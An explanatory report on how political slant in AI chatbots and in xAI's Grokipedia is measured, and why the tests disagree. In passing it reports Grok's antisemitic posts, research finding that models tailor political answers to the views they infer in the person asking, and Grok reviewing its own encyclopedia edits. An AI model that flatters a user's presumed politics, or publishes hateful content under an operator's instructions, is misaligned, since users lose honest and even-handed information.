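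The direction of a political shift can also be hard to predict. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), Terry trained one model to support coastal US teams and another to support southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers changed, but Terry found no clear reason why they changed as they did.

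### What this can explain about Grok

No public evidence shows that ideological generalisation caused Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025. Fine-tuning experiments show that this can happen, but xAI blamed Grok's instructions, not the underlying model. PolitiFact attributed Grok's repeated failures to both its training material and its instructions. Without Grok's training data, outsiders can't check whether narrow political examples played a part.

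Another possibility is that Grok inferred a persona from its instructions. A model told to be blunt and offensive could have filled in the rest of the persona from similar characters online. But xAI's simpler explanation, that Grok echoed the threads it was answering, accounts for many of the posts without an inferred persona.

### Rules about which sources to distrust

A rule about sources changes the evidence before the model weighs it. Suppose a chatbot searches the web and finds ten reports on a factual question. Eight are from newspapers, and seven of those say yes. The other two are from partisan blogs, and both say no. Overall, the reports favor yes by seven to three. If a rule excludes the newspapers, only the two blog reports remain, and the chatbot could give the wrong answer even if it weighs them fairly.

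A weaker rule has the same problem to a lesser degree. According to eWeek, one of the instructions xAI later blamed told Grok to be "extremely skeptical". Equal skepticism toward every source would leave their relative weight unchanged, but by telling Grok to presume that the media were biased, xAI gave more relative weight to everything else, including posts on X.

Such rules also act on models that already favor some sources. For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different outlets' names, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favored certain outlets. In a test with real articles from AllSides, a site that shows left, center and right coverage of the same events, the source influenced the models' choices more than the content did. Khan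 and colleagues think this helps explain why earlier studies found a left-leaning skew in the news that models recommend.

A preference for a source isn't necessarily a political slant. When the models chose between research papers, they picked the one from a leading medical journal 96% of the time when the topic was health but only 19% of the time when it was computer vision, which is sensible. Some models also favored news outlets with fewer followers, which is harder to justify.

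Telling the models to ignore their source preferences mostly didn't work, so a company that wants to change those preferences may try a blunter method, such as excluding certain outlets or telling the model to presume those outlets are biased. But if the model favored a news agency because its reports are usually accurate, cancelling that preference would make the model's answers less accurate, even as it drew more evenly on different sources.

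## Where do the models lean now, and why do the tests disagree?

Most leading models still lean left when they write about politics, but how far they lean depends on the test, and the same model can lean left on one test and right on another. In June 2026 the Washington Post found that Grok made left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. Four months later, Grok mostly picked Republicans when Convovo made it choose election candidates. The two tests used different versions of Grok, but they also differed in nearly every other way.

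### Thirty-word answers

For the Post, Schaul sent more than two dozen political questions to six models through their APIs, with personalization off. A system prompt limited answers to 30 words and banned the first person. A reporter then recorded whether each answer gave a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results by model:

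| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

GPT-5.5 gave a purely right-leaning answer once. Claude and Gemini never did, and gave both sides in the rest of their answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, though still fewer than left-leaning ones.

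These percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, which would make each answer worth about 3 points. Claude and Grok would then differ by one answer, so their order means little, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini would differ by 22, too many to be an accident. The Post also asked each question five times and found that the shares stayed fairly stable.

OpenAI and Google said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that most people don't use Claude this way and that it usually has more room for context. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, didn't respond.

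The word limit probably does matter, since a model short of space may drop the second side. But 30 words are enough to give both sides of many questions. This example uses 26: "Supporters say a national popular vote would count every ballot equally. Opponents say the electoral college protects smaller states and makes candidates campaign across the country." Gemini gave a similar two-sided answer nearly every time.

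A bigger problem is what counts as left-leaning. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Only Gemini gave an argument in favor, saying that conquest could strengthen the economy. The other five models' answers presumably counted as left-leaning, although many conservatives would also oppose such a war. As The Decoder points out, the right-leaning position on some of the topics conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights, so a one-sided answer isn't always a fault.

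An average can also hide what a company has done on one topic. Grok's answer on trans rights was purely right-leaning and matched Musk's public position. The Decoder suspects deliberate intervention, but one answer is weak evidence of that.

### Slant as Americans see it

Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford originally wrote the Post's questions for a study of how slanted Americans find AI models' answers. They showed people unlabeled answers from two models side by side and asked about the answers' political slant. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of 24 models on 30 topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted, the same order the Post found a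 year later.

Stanford GSB reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a slant in the models of seven. The study allowed answers longer than the Post's 30-word limit, so that limit can't be the only reason for the left lean.

Andrew Hall, one of the Dartmouth and Stanford researchers, describes a newer run of their test in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. It covered the major models released by late summer 2025, and this time people rated Grok the most left-slanted. The choice of system prompt may explain why this seems to contradict the New York Times test, in which xAI's July edits moved Grok to the right. The researchers used their own prompt, so they may have tested something close to the version without xAI's instructions, which answered much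 like its rivals.

Perceived slant depends on where raters think the middle is. Raters could also mistake an accurate answer for a slanted one if the evidence favors one side. Hall's team tried to limit such mistakes by choosing questions with no clear right answer. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers as better than answers that favored their own side. Simply telling the models to be neutral made their answers seem less left-leaning, especially to Republicans.

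### Naming one candidate

Convovo's test left no room for neutrality. On October 21, 2026, it asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. The prompt gave only the name of the race, demanded one candidate, and told the model not to hedge or merely describe both sides. The models could search the web, and Convovo asked about each race three times. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, worked out these totals from the published data:

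| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Picked a Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Picked a Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Main party's share of two-party picks | 97.4% Democratic | 91.7% Republican |

The headline percentages leave out refusals and picks from outside the two main parties. With those answers included, both models still favored one party heavily. GPT-6.1 Sol recommended a Democrat 75% of the time, and Grok recommended a Republican 66% of the time.

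Convovo then turned search off and listed the candidates with their parties. Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Because Convovo changed two things at once, this comparison can't show whether Grok's earlier picks depended on its search results. The party labels may instead have made Grok refuse more often. Either way, Grok's 92% isn't a preference that appears whenever someone asks it to choose.

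A model's strong preference between candidates can also differ from its views on policy. Grok 4.3 often made left-leaning arguments about individual issues, but a later version recommended Republicans. The update may explain some of the difference, but voters can also agree with one party on most issues and vote for the other.

### The companies' own tests

Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published a test of even-handedness in November 2025, as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". The test uses pairs of prompts on the same subject, one from a left-leaning point of view and one from a right-leaning one, and an AI grader checks whether both get help of similar quality. A model that wrote a long defense of one position and a single sentence for the other would score low. The test also measures how often a model acknowledges opposing views and how often it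 refuses. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that Anthropic conceded there is no agreed definition of political bias.

*Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness* reports scores of 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 94% for Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) gives newer scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

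Two months later, the next Opus model gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers to the Post. The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Anthropic tests whether Claude helps conservatives and progressives equally well with their requests. The Post asked neutral questions and looked at which arguments the model included.

OpenAI published its test a month before Anthropic did. It has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. One version of a border question mentions "racist border militarization", and another describes the country as being invaded. GPT-5 thinking grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored at worst 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Even the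 answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. That is far below the Post's 80%, partly because OpenAI counted all answers, including those about recipes and computer code. If one answer in 100 were about politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones, which still leaves a large gap. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in the definition of bias and the length of the answers, although GPT-5.5 is also newer than the models OpenAI tested.

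### Choices a model would normally avoid

Many of the tests that find a left lean use multiple-choice questions. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) argues that this format can create a lean that doesn't appear in ordinary writing. For example, if a model has to agree or disagree that government should regulate companies more, it can't reply that there are arguments on both sides.

Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to two versions of a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B. The version without alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as a helpful assistant, produced both left-leaning and right-leaning completions. It called Medicare for All "a disaster for the American people" and abortion access "a right, not a privilege". The aligned version completed every political sentence neutrally, usually by describing the issue or listing several perspectives.

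This is a good reason to distrust quizzes as a guide to what users read, but it can't explain the Post's results, because GPT-5.5 could have described both sides in that test and usually didn't. Tam studied one small model from 2024, and other companies may have trained their models differently.

The test format can also hide a slant. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) points out that many chatbots answer a direct question about abortion by saying that an AI has no opinions. A tester who accepts that reply will call the model neutral, while a tester who forces the model to choose an option will record a preference that most users would never see. The paper proposes testing models in longer conversations, in which a simulated user argues with them.

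*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put models under pressure in another way. It used 20 role-play scenarios, such as a dispute about forming a union at work, and took each model through four stages that pushed it towards a decision. On a scale from 100 (liberal) to −100 (conservative), seven of the eight models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok averaged −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that the researchers couldn't rule out a true average of zero.

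Even two sets of policy questions can give different results. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the 75 questions of Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, and then asked them to vote on real Swiss referendums. The models leaned left on the questionnaire but agreed most with two centrist parties on the referendums. Two models voted no on 83–94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones, so they seemed biased against change of any kind. If many models share this bias, they would look conservative on a test made up of left-wing proposals and progressive on one made up of right-wing proposals.

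The language of the questions can also change a model's answers. Barmettler found that GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in different languages 98% of the time, but a Mistral model did so only 50% of the time. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open models in 14 languages and found that language was one of the largest outside influences on their scores, especially on economics. Its economic scale used only 18 questions, so a few changed answers could noticeably shift a model's score.

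### The API and the app

The Post and Convovo both tested the models through APIs, while most people use an app. An app adds the company's own instructions, search tools and often a memory of the user's earlier conversations. OpenAI objected to Convovo's results on these grounds, and the difference was large. When Convovo asked the ChatGPT and Grok apps its question, both refused to name a candidate.

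An API doesn't give access to a bare model either. Convovo wrote no system prompt, but each of its requests to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens (words or parts of words) that Convovo couldn't read or remove. They might be instructions about politics or just directions for using the search tool.

Researchers at Princeton tested the ChatGPT app itself shortly before the midterm elections. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races let a browser extension send questions from their own accounts. Some were requests for voting advice, such as whom to vote for in Texas if the cost of living mattered most. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to these requests, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol named one in 78% of its answers in Convovo's test.

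So Convovo's numbers are weak evidence of the advice ChatGPT's users normally get. They matter more for products that other companies build on the API, such as an app that recommends candidates. The Princeton questions also didn't forbid hedging, so the difference between 2 in 576 and 78% comes partly from the wording.

An answer can favor a side without endorsing anyone, however. The Princeton researchers asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models then rated the answers from −3 (favors Democrats) to 3 (favors Republicans) without knowing which had used memory. Since ChatGPT never answers in exactly the same way twice, the researchers calculated:

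effect of memory = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers with the same setting

The effect was about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers with memory also moved slightly towards the user's own party. These preliminary results suggest that personalization makes slant a little worse. Schaul recalls that in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered personalization as the solution to people's different ideas of neutrality.

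### Who seems to be asking

A stronger hint about the user changes the models' answers far more. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* gave six leading models 500 Pew survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ widely. For each question, it measured how far a model's answers would have to shift to match those of each party's supporters, then counted how often each party was closer.

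| How the question was introduced | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

When users didn't introduce themselves, the models mostly guessed that a researcher, pollster or academic was asking. On the 30 most partisan questions, they predicted 75% of the time that this person wanted the answer Democrats prefer. The researchers conclude that part of the usual left lean comes from models tailoring their answers to a tester they assume is progressive.

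The large shift to the right shows that these models don't hold one fixed position. It is less clear how much of the original lean comes from sycophancy. A model that leaned left for other reasons would also have more room to move right than left, and its guess about what the tester wanted might repeat its own answer. The researchers accept that the left lean under ordinary test conditions is real.

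OpenAI's test seems to show the opposite, but it measured something different. Charged liberal prompts made its models less objective than charged conservative ones did. Suppose a model starts 2 points left of neutral. A liberal prompt that pushes it 1 point further left leaves it 3 points left, and a conservative prompt that pushes it 4 points right leaves it 2 points right. The conservative prompt moves the model more, even though the liberal prompt leaves it further from neutral.

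### Who does the judging

Companies like using AI models as graders because the models can score thousands of answers cheaply. But a grader may have a slant too. Khetan and Khetan checked this by giving their three AI judges one clearly left-leaning, one clearly right-leaning and one balanced answer. The balanced answer scored 15.5 points to the left.

If that offset applied to every answer, Claude's score of 25 would put it 9 points left of balance, while Grok's −8 would put it 23 points to the right. Claude would then be closer to the center than Grok, which appeared closest of all the models before the adjustment. One balanced answer isn't enough to correct the whole scale, but it shows that we can't safely assume a score of zero is neutral.

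The scoring scheme may cause some of this offset. The judges rated ten traits, which the researchers split evenly between liberal and conservative. The traits included moral certainty and nuanced pragmatism. If nuanced pragmatism counted as liberal, a careful answer would score as left-leaning whatever position it took.

Graders can also apply different standards of fairness. Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade 250 of its prompts, and the *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 and Claude differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only said the issue was complex instead of doing what the user asked, or in which one side got a noticeably more persuasive case. Claude marked both kinds as uneven. Claude's stricter reading seems closer to Anthropic's stated goal of equal quality, but Llama's low score of 66% still depends partly on the grader.

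Hall thinks companies shouldn't grade themselves at all. In Free Systems, he argues that a model may fail to detect a slant it shares, and that AI ratings often differ from those of ordinary Americans. The public would also have little reason to trust the results. Human raters may also miss a slant if they all share one political outlook. The Dartmouth and Stanford study used thousands of raters from both parties. The Post relied mainly on one reporter, but it published its data and code, so other people can check the reporter's decisions.

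### How Arya can be both conservative and left-leaning

Several of these differences can combine, as in the results for Gab's chatbot Arya. Arya was the most right-wing model on the Brookings quizzes in 2025. In the Post's test a year later, half its answers contained only left-leaning arguments, although Gab says it built Arya on "Christian values and conservative principles".

The difference in format is one likely reason. Arya only had to choose conservative answers to look conservative on a quiz, but in the Post's test it had to produce its own right-leaning arguments, and its initial training text may have contained more left-leaning ones.

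Arya may also have been missing the conservative instructions that Gab seems to give it. The Post used a system prompt about length and style, and if this replaced Gab's, the newspaper was mostly testing the underlying model. But Gab may add hidden text to API requests, as xAI seems to do, or it may have changed the model between the two tests.

A tester could separate the first two explanations by asking the current Arya the same 30 questions in multiple-choice and short-answer form, both in Gab's app and through the API. If its written answers leaned right in the app and left through the API, missing instructions would be the likely cause. If they leaned left in both while its multiple-choice answers leaned right, Gab would have changed which options Arya picks without changing much of what it writes.

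## Is Grokipedia more neutral than Wikipedia, or slanted the other way?

Grokipedia is xAI's rival to Wikipedia, written by Grok instead of human volunteers. Researchers have so far found it less neutral than Wikipedia, but not simply slanted the other way. It treats economically right-wing politicians more favorably than Wikipedia does, but its biographies of very liberal American politicians also read as more liberal than Wikipedia's.

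The results of chatbot tests depend heavily on how the tester words the questions. Researchers can avoid that problem with encyclopedias by directly comparing Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's articles on thousands of the same people.

### How Grok rewrote Wikipedia

xAI launched Grokipedia on October 27, 2025. Musk promised that it would "purge out the propaganda" in Wikipedia, according to Conger, in *Elon Musk challenges Wikipedia with his own AI encyclopedia*. He had already called Wikipedia woke and backed claims that it leans left, as Paoli (2025) reports in *Elon Musk’s ‘Grokipedia’ cites Wikipedia as a source*. On a podcast that week, Musk said he had asked xAI to have Grok go through the top million Wikipedia articles, fix mistakes and add context, according to EDMO, a European project that monitors disinformation. Readers can suggest changes, but only Grok can make them.

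At launch, much of Grokipedia was copied or adapted from Wikipedia. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded nearly all of its roughly 885,000 articles and compared them with Wikipedia's. (Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, a business linked to Wikipedia, but did this study independently.) About 56% of the articles carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia, and these were on average 90% similar to the originals. The rest were on average 77% similar, and some of them were also word-for-word copies, including one that reproduced a typo.

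Grok had changed controversial articles the most. Of 2,056 articles on topics that Wikipedia lists as controversial, 93% lacked the notice. For instance, Wikipedia's article on media bias in the United States opens with the history of partisan newspapers, while Grokipedia's opens with the "left-liberal slant" of mainstream outlets.

### The evidence against Wikipedia

Musk's complaint about Wikipedia has some support. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites a 2024 report by David Rozado, who also ran many of the early chatbot tests. Rozado found that Wikipedia articles tended to associate right-of-center public figures with more negative sentiment than left-of-center ones, though the effect was mild to moderate. Earlier work by the economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu found that many articles on US politics had a political slant, but that the slant weakened over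 time. They later found less bias in articles that editors had revised more often.

If one group of politicians had more scandals than another, an accurate encyclopedia would describe it more negatively, so a difference in sentiment is not enough to show slant. Comparing two encyclopedias' articles about the same politician largely removes this problem because the record is the same, but it doesn't show which article is right.

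### Four AI judges

Vlahos and colleagues started with a database of government members in 177 countries who served between 2016 and 2023. In March 2026, they collected articles on 1,394 of these politicians who had a usable article in both encyclopedias. They didn't know each politician's own views, so they used experts' ratings of the politician's party on nine scales, including economic policy, LGBT equality and commitment to democratic norms.

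Four AI models then rated every article on a scale from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) through 0 (neutral) to 2 (strongly biased in favor). The bias score in the table is the average distance from zero in either direction.

| Judge | Neutral articles, Grokipedia | Neutral articles, Wikipedia | Bias score, Grokipedia | Bias score, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% | 0.95 | 0.71 |
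| Grok 4 | 65.6% | 70.0% | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.1% | 89.7% | 0.20 | 0.13 |

All four judges rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia, including Grok, which wrote Grokipedia. When the judges found bias in either encyclopedia, it more often favored the politician.

The researchers also estimated whom each encyclopedia favored. The next table shows how much an article's rating changes when the politician's party scores one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher on one scale and the same on the others.

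| The party is more... | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| economically right-wing | +0.221 | no clear effect |
| committed to democratic norms | +0.119 | no clear effect |
| supportive of LGBT equality | −0.095 | +0.077 |
| inclined to avoid populist rhetoric | −0.066 | no clear effect |
| supportive of women's equality at work | −0.050 | no clear effect |
| opposed to ideas of cultural superiority | −0.047 | no clear effect |
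| open to immigration | no clear effect | +0.036 |

Wikipedia favored socially liberal politicians, as its critics would expect, but its largest effect was about a third the size of Grokipedia's, and it didn't clearly penalize the economic right. Even Grokipedia's largest effect was less than a quarter of a step on the five-point scale, so most readers probably wouldn't notice it in a single article. Grokipedia also favored parties committed to democratic norms, which isn't an obviously right-wing preference.

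### How far to trust the judges

The AI models used as judges may be slanted themselves. Most leading models lean left, and a left-leaning judge might detect praise for a conservative more readily than praise for a liberal. That would exaggerate Grokipedia's bias and understate Wikipedia's.

Grok's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Vlahos and colleagues used Grok through its API, and the New York Times had found that Grok without xAI's editorial instructions answered political questions much like its rivals. The panel may therefore have had no conservative judge. Grok's ratings also showed the smallest difference, with only 62 more Wikipedia articles than Grokipedia articles rated neutral.

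Another objection is that the judges' instructions defined neutrality in terms close to Wikipedia's policy. The researchers removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 article pairs. The judges gave the same rating 86% of the time, so the definition probably didn't produce the result.

The judges agreed much less about how many articles are biased. All four gave the same rating to only 24% of the articles, and Claude was far stricter than DeepSeek. The direction of the difference between the encyclopedias is therefore more reliable than its size. No human raters checked the judges' ratings.

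### A stretched spectrum

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, looked only at American politicians and used a simpler tool. Political DEBATE is a program that estimates, for each sentence, the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals. For a whole biography, the researchers calculated:

lean = average probability of supporting conservatives − average probability of supporting liberals

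Both encyclopedias report that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law against most abortions in 2019. Only Grokipedia's sentence describes him as a "longstanding pro-life advocate". The program put the probability that the author supports conservatives at almost 0 for Wikipedia's sentence and almost 1 for Grokipedia's. The lean of his whole biography rose from 0.056 in Wikipedia to 0.182 in Grokipedia, about the average change for a Republican.

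In February 2026, 89% of 572 biographies of Republican politicians leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Among 590 biographies of Democrats, 53% did, and the average difference between the two sites was almost zero. The researchers repeated the test in November, five days after the midterm elections, with 1,614 politicians. The averages for the original politicians had barely changed, although xAI seems to have rewritten much of Grokipedia in March.

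This looks like a favor to Republicans, but the politicians' own ideology explains it better. For 1,022 of them, Koch and Posztos had a score based on votes in Congress, which runs roughly from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Lean rose with this score on both encyclopedias, but about twice as steeply on Grokipedia (0.437 per point, against 0.210). The difference between the two biographies follows the line:

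shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

The table applies this formula to five invented politicians and compares it with a uniform shift of 0.067.

| Ideology score | Uniform shift | Shift on Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 (very liberal) | 0.067 right | 0.069 left |
| −0.3 | 0.067 right | 0.001 left |
| 0 | 0.067 right | 0.067 right |
| 0.3 | 0.067 right | 0.135 right |
| 0.6 (very conservative) | 0.067 right | 0.203 right |

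Biographies of Democrats with scores more liberal than about −0.3 tend to move left, and those of more moderate Democrats tend to move right, so the party's average hardly changes.

Grokipedia's overall shift favors the right, but it doesn't favor one side whatever the subject. A mirror image of a left-slanted encyclopedia would push every biography to the right by the same amount, so moving them all back would correct it. Moving every Grokipedia biography 0.067 to the left would remove the overall shift, but the gap between liberals and conservatives would still be about twice as wide as on Wikipedia.

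Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. They found no sign that it favors Musk's candidates in particular. The biographies of 27 Republicans in races where his political group, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000 moved right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similar races without its money. That gap could easily be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out modest favoritism.

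### Describing views or taking sides

A steeper line isn't necessarily a distortion. An accurate biography of a conservative senator will contain conservative ideas, and the program can't reliably distinguish describing a position from supporting it. Wikipedia's line slopes upward too, and nobody knows how steep the line should be. If Wikipedia says too little about what politicians believe, some of Grokipedia's extra lean could come from including useful information.

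The DeWine sentence shows how hard it is to tell these apart, because it adds a true and relevant fact but in the words that opponents of abortion use for themselves. The pattern also appeared in the third of pairs that were closest in length, so longer articles don't explain it. A word count that used no language model partly supported the pattern. Phrases typical of Republican speeches in Congress were more common in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans than in Wikipedia's, with no such difference for Democrats. The count didn't test whether very liberal politicians' biographies really move left.

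The two studies' findings about liberals seem to conflict, but both can be true. Vlahos and colleagues found that Grokipedia was less favorable to politicians from socially liberal parties, while Koch and Posztos found that it made liberal Americans' biographies sound more liberal. In Democrats' biographies, Grokipedia raised the two probabilities almost equally, perhaps because it included more of the politicians' own arguments and more of their opponents' criticism.

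Triedman and Mantzarlis give two examples of such criticism. Grokipedia's introduction to Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress, mentioned "notable controversies". Its article on the British prime minister Keir Starmer included complaints about his record as a prosecutor, one of which Musk had made himself. Triedman and Mantzarlis chose these articles for their sharp differences from Wikipedia's, so the examples don't show how common such criticism is. The samples also differ, since only 75 of the 1,394 politicians in the study by Vlahos and colleagues were American.

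### Sources and accuracy

Neither study checked whether the articles were true, which tone alone can't show. The sources they cite give some indirect evidence.

Wikipedia's editors rate sources as reliable, unreliable or bad enough to blacklist. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that sources rated generally reliable made up 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's. Sources rated generally unreliable made up 2.9% of Wikipedia's citations and 5.4% of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy website InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. These are very few citations for an encyclopedia of that size. On controversial topics, however, 21.7% of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one blacklisted source.

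Musk could fairly object that this list is part of what he's complaining about. Wikipedia's editors no longer call Fox News a reliable source, for example. But Triedman and Mantzarlis also used scores that combine several outside ratings of news sites, and the result was similar. Sites with high scores received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Neither measure covers most of the sources. Grokipedia does better on academic sites, which made up 19 of its 100 most-cited sites, compared with two for Wikipedia, whose rules favor secondary sources.

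Grokipedia's news sources also lean further right than Wikipedia's. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compared 17,790 pairs of heavily edited articles and scored each article by the political leaning of the outlets it cited. It found a shift to the right among articles that Grok had changed a lot, especially those on history and religion. A right-leaning outlet can be accurate, so this is better evidence of slant than of error.

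More worryingly, Grokipedia cites Grok, so the answer to one user's leading question can become a source for other readers. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to Grok conversations that users had shared. In one, a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt. Grok labelled its findings "some solid, some speculative", and Grokipedia cited the conversation for a claim in the article's first section.

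All these citation counts date from late 2025. xAI's next version of Grokipedia cut the average article in Vlahos and colleagues' sample from about 15,500 words to 6,500, so the current figures may be better or worse.

### Who corrects the encyclopedia

Wikipedia's editors argue about its slant in public, and anyone can edit most articles. Grokipedia replaces this process with a review by Grok. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta, who studies online influence, says Grokipedia mistakes "algorithmic output for neutrality".

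Grokipedia's review of suggested edits didn't work for several months in 2026. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, found no sign of any change to an article after April 24. By August, about 13,000 suggestions were waiting, including several to add that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. An omission like that has no political direction, but other AI systems that use Grokipedia as a source can repeat it. They had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March, compared with about 25 million times for Wikipedia.

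DiResta and Robertson don't think an AI encyclopedia is a bad idea in itself, and they call many of Grokipedia's articles thorough and well structured. On October 1, IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) reported that Grokipedia was accepting edits again and that a new version had changed its design.

Before the freeze, xAI's automated systems had submitted more than half of the edit requests in DiResta and Robertson's sample, so Grok was often reviewing its own suggestions. When used as a judge, Grok rated about a third of Grokipedia's articles as biased, so it can detect some of its own bias, and xAI could use it to flag such articles for revision. But Grok's ratings showed less difference between the two encyclopedias than any other judge's, so an outside reviewer would probably catch more.

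## Does moving a model's slant make it more accurate?

Moving a model's slant makes its answers more accurate only where the slant was causing errors. Many of the mistakes testers find in chatbots' answers, such as a wrong stock price or an outdated voting deadline, have nothing to do with politics, so changing the slant wouldn't fix them. Changing it can also cause new errors. On at least one question, xAI's edits to Grok in July 2025 seem to have replaced an answer the evidence supported with one it contradicted.

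### Three answers about political violence

The question was whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. Versions of Grok from three successive months in 2025 answered it differently:

- In May, Grok said it couldn't answer "without neutral statistics".
- In June, it said right-wing violence had been "more frequent and deadly".
- In July, after xAI told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, it said the left "has been associated with more violent incidents".

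According to The Decoder, the May and July answers come from the New York Times test of xAI's old prompts. The June answer was a live reply on X, so the thread or Grok's search results may also have influenced it.

Gizmodo's *Elon Says He's Working to 'Fix' Grok After AI Disagrees With Him* (2025) quotes more of the June reply, in which Grok also wrote that left-wing violence was rising but more often targeted property, and that definitions of violence vary. Musk called the answer "objectively false". When another user asked whether Grok agreed with Musk, Grok largely kept to its answer and cited 267 right-wing incidents with 91 deaths and 66 left-wing incidents with 19 deaths.

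Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, keep one of the main datasets. CSIS's *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025) covers 750 terrorist attacks and foiled plots between 1994 and July 4, 2025. It includes premeditated violence or threats of violence by people outside government, intended to achieve political goals through their psychological effect.

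| CSIS count | Left-wing | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents, 2016 to July 4, 2025 | 41 | 152 |
| Deaths, past ten years | 13 | 112 |
| Incidents, January 1 to July 4, 2025 | 5 | 1 |
| Deaths, January 1 to July 4, 2025 | 0 | 2 |

The 152 figure comes from Axios' *Study* (2025) and may leave out foiled plots, which the 41 includes. If so, the real gap is wider. Even without that adjustment, right-wing incidents outnumber left-wing ones by nearly four to one, and deaths by nearly nine to one.

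In the first half of 2025, CSIS counted five left-wing incidents and one right-wing incident, the first time in more than 30 years that left-wing incidents had outnumbered right-wing ones. However, the only deaths came from the right-wing attack, in which a gunman killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband. The 2025 counts also barely change the totals since 2016. If there were four more left-wing than right-wing incidents every half-year, the totals would not be equal until about 2039.

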